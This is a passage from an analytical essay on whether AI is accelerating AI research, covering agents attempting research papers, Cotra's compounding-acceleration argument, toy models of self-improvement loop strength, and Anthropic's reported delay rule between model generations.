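### Research from start to finish

A more direct test is to give AI agents a research question and see whether experts accept the result. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the unpublished work rejected both of the agents' papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

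Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Both models are also older than the ones METR considered most informative. Still, the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. Engineering that once took days is now the easy part, but the agents fell short on the research as a whole.

### Superintelligence within a year?

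Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In a post the day after the report's release, she called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. In the subtitle, she adds that "if acceleration compounds", the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra first argues that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work far more than twice as fast. AI becomes more capable partly through better software and partly through more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, or 0.5 out of a total of 1. If the total doubles to 2 and compute still contributes 0.5, software must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If compute used to contribute a third, software must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and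 AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Better software takes experiments as well as labour. She assumes that the two matter equally, so that

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiments)

With the same computing power for experiments, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so the figure must be higher after several months at the faster pace. She guesses it is about 10.

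This is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported in the Slack polls, which Cotra finds surprising, but the polls are such weak evidence that the match adds little. The square root matters more because it corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. At the 0.5 considered earlier, extra labour alone could never have doubled software progress. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, the strictest view of the compute bottleneck is probably wrong, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments or AI helped them learn more from each experiment.

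From there, Cotra expects better AI to speed up researchers further, which produces better AI sooner. A simple series, cruder than a real forecast, shows how this could fit into a year. Anthropic has just made two years of progress, measured at its old pace, in one year. Suppose the pace doubles with each further two years' worth of progress. The next two years' worth then takes six months, the two years' worth after that takes three, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12 months.

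The measurements so far, fitted with two straight lines, show the pace of progress doubling once. They can't show whether it will double again, let alone whether it will keep doubling after each fixed amount of progress. If the pace stays where it is, progress that would have taken a decade at the old rate will take five years, which would be very fast but not an explosion. And since ideas get harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more labour just to maintain that pace.

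METR's staff saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. They weren't confident, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. Still, the forecasting record gives some reason to take Cotra seriously. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

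### How strong is the loop?

Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion two months before METR's report. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and even stronger to run away. He expects superhuman AI in fields where a machine can check the answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, but thinks a runaway process would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

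A toy model helps to compare his figure with METR's. Suppose that every unit of progress made by people lets AI add g units, which let it add g² more, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

The loop sustains itself only if g reaches 1. If it is 5 to 10 times too weak, g is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by 11% to 25%. The same formula gives a value of g for each speed-up that METR's staff considered plausible, if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration:

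| Total speed-up | Pace without AI | g |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.53 |

METR's central estimate makes the loop at least twice as strong as Naam's figure does, although its lowest estimate is within his range. In every row, g is still well below 1. The toy model leaves out delays and the growing difficulty of research, and it treats g as fixed. But g should rise as AI takes over more of the work, so a doubling of the pace could either be stable or be a stage on the way to a takeoff.

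Cunningham and colleagues' economic analysis of recursive self-improvement falls between Naam's view and Cotra's. It found that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but was getting stronger. METR published a summary of the paper in July, so this estimate also predates the November assessment. METR's result fits the view of Cunningham and colleagues at least as well as it fits Cotra's extrapolation, since it suggests stronger feedback than anyone had measured before but gives no sign that the acceleration has become self-sustaining.

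Naam's evidence about OpenAI has held up differently from his estimate of the loop. METR's data come from another company and don't measure how long OpenAI's agents can work without help. AI could double the pace of research while failing at most long tasks, if people give it short tasks and quickly discard the failures.

### A faster loop with people in it

These findings are a problem for the imitation argument. Anthropic's models all began with pretraining on mostly human text, and they are helping to produce more capable successors at an increasing rate. Anyone who holds that LLMs can't contribute to a chain of improving machines now has to account for METR's 80% figure.

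A defender can still say that people are doing the improving, and that AI is only a very fast assistant, as step 4 would allow, while the new ideas remain human. The interviews partly support this. The researcher whose team now runs the experiments it used to skip was describing more attempts rather than cleverer ones, and a model no better than a competent engineer could have helped in that way. But this defends the claim about ability while giving up the claim about takeoff. If assistants with no better ideas than their users can double the pace of research, the limits of imitation don't stop LLMs from starting a takeoff unless some essential part of the work, such as judging which results matter, stays out of AI's reach.

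Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that part to shrink. In a 30 November essay, he wrote that AI still can't create the next generation of AI by itself, but "may be capable of it in the near future". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and outsiders can't easily check the dates.

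The rule, if Anthropic keeps to it, sets a minimum time between model generations. A loop that needed a new frontier model for each round could complete at most 26 rounds a year. That would still allow an extremely fast takeoff, and the rule applies only to Anthropic.
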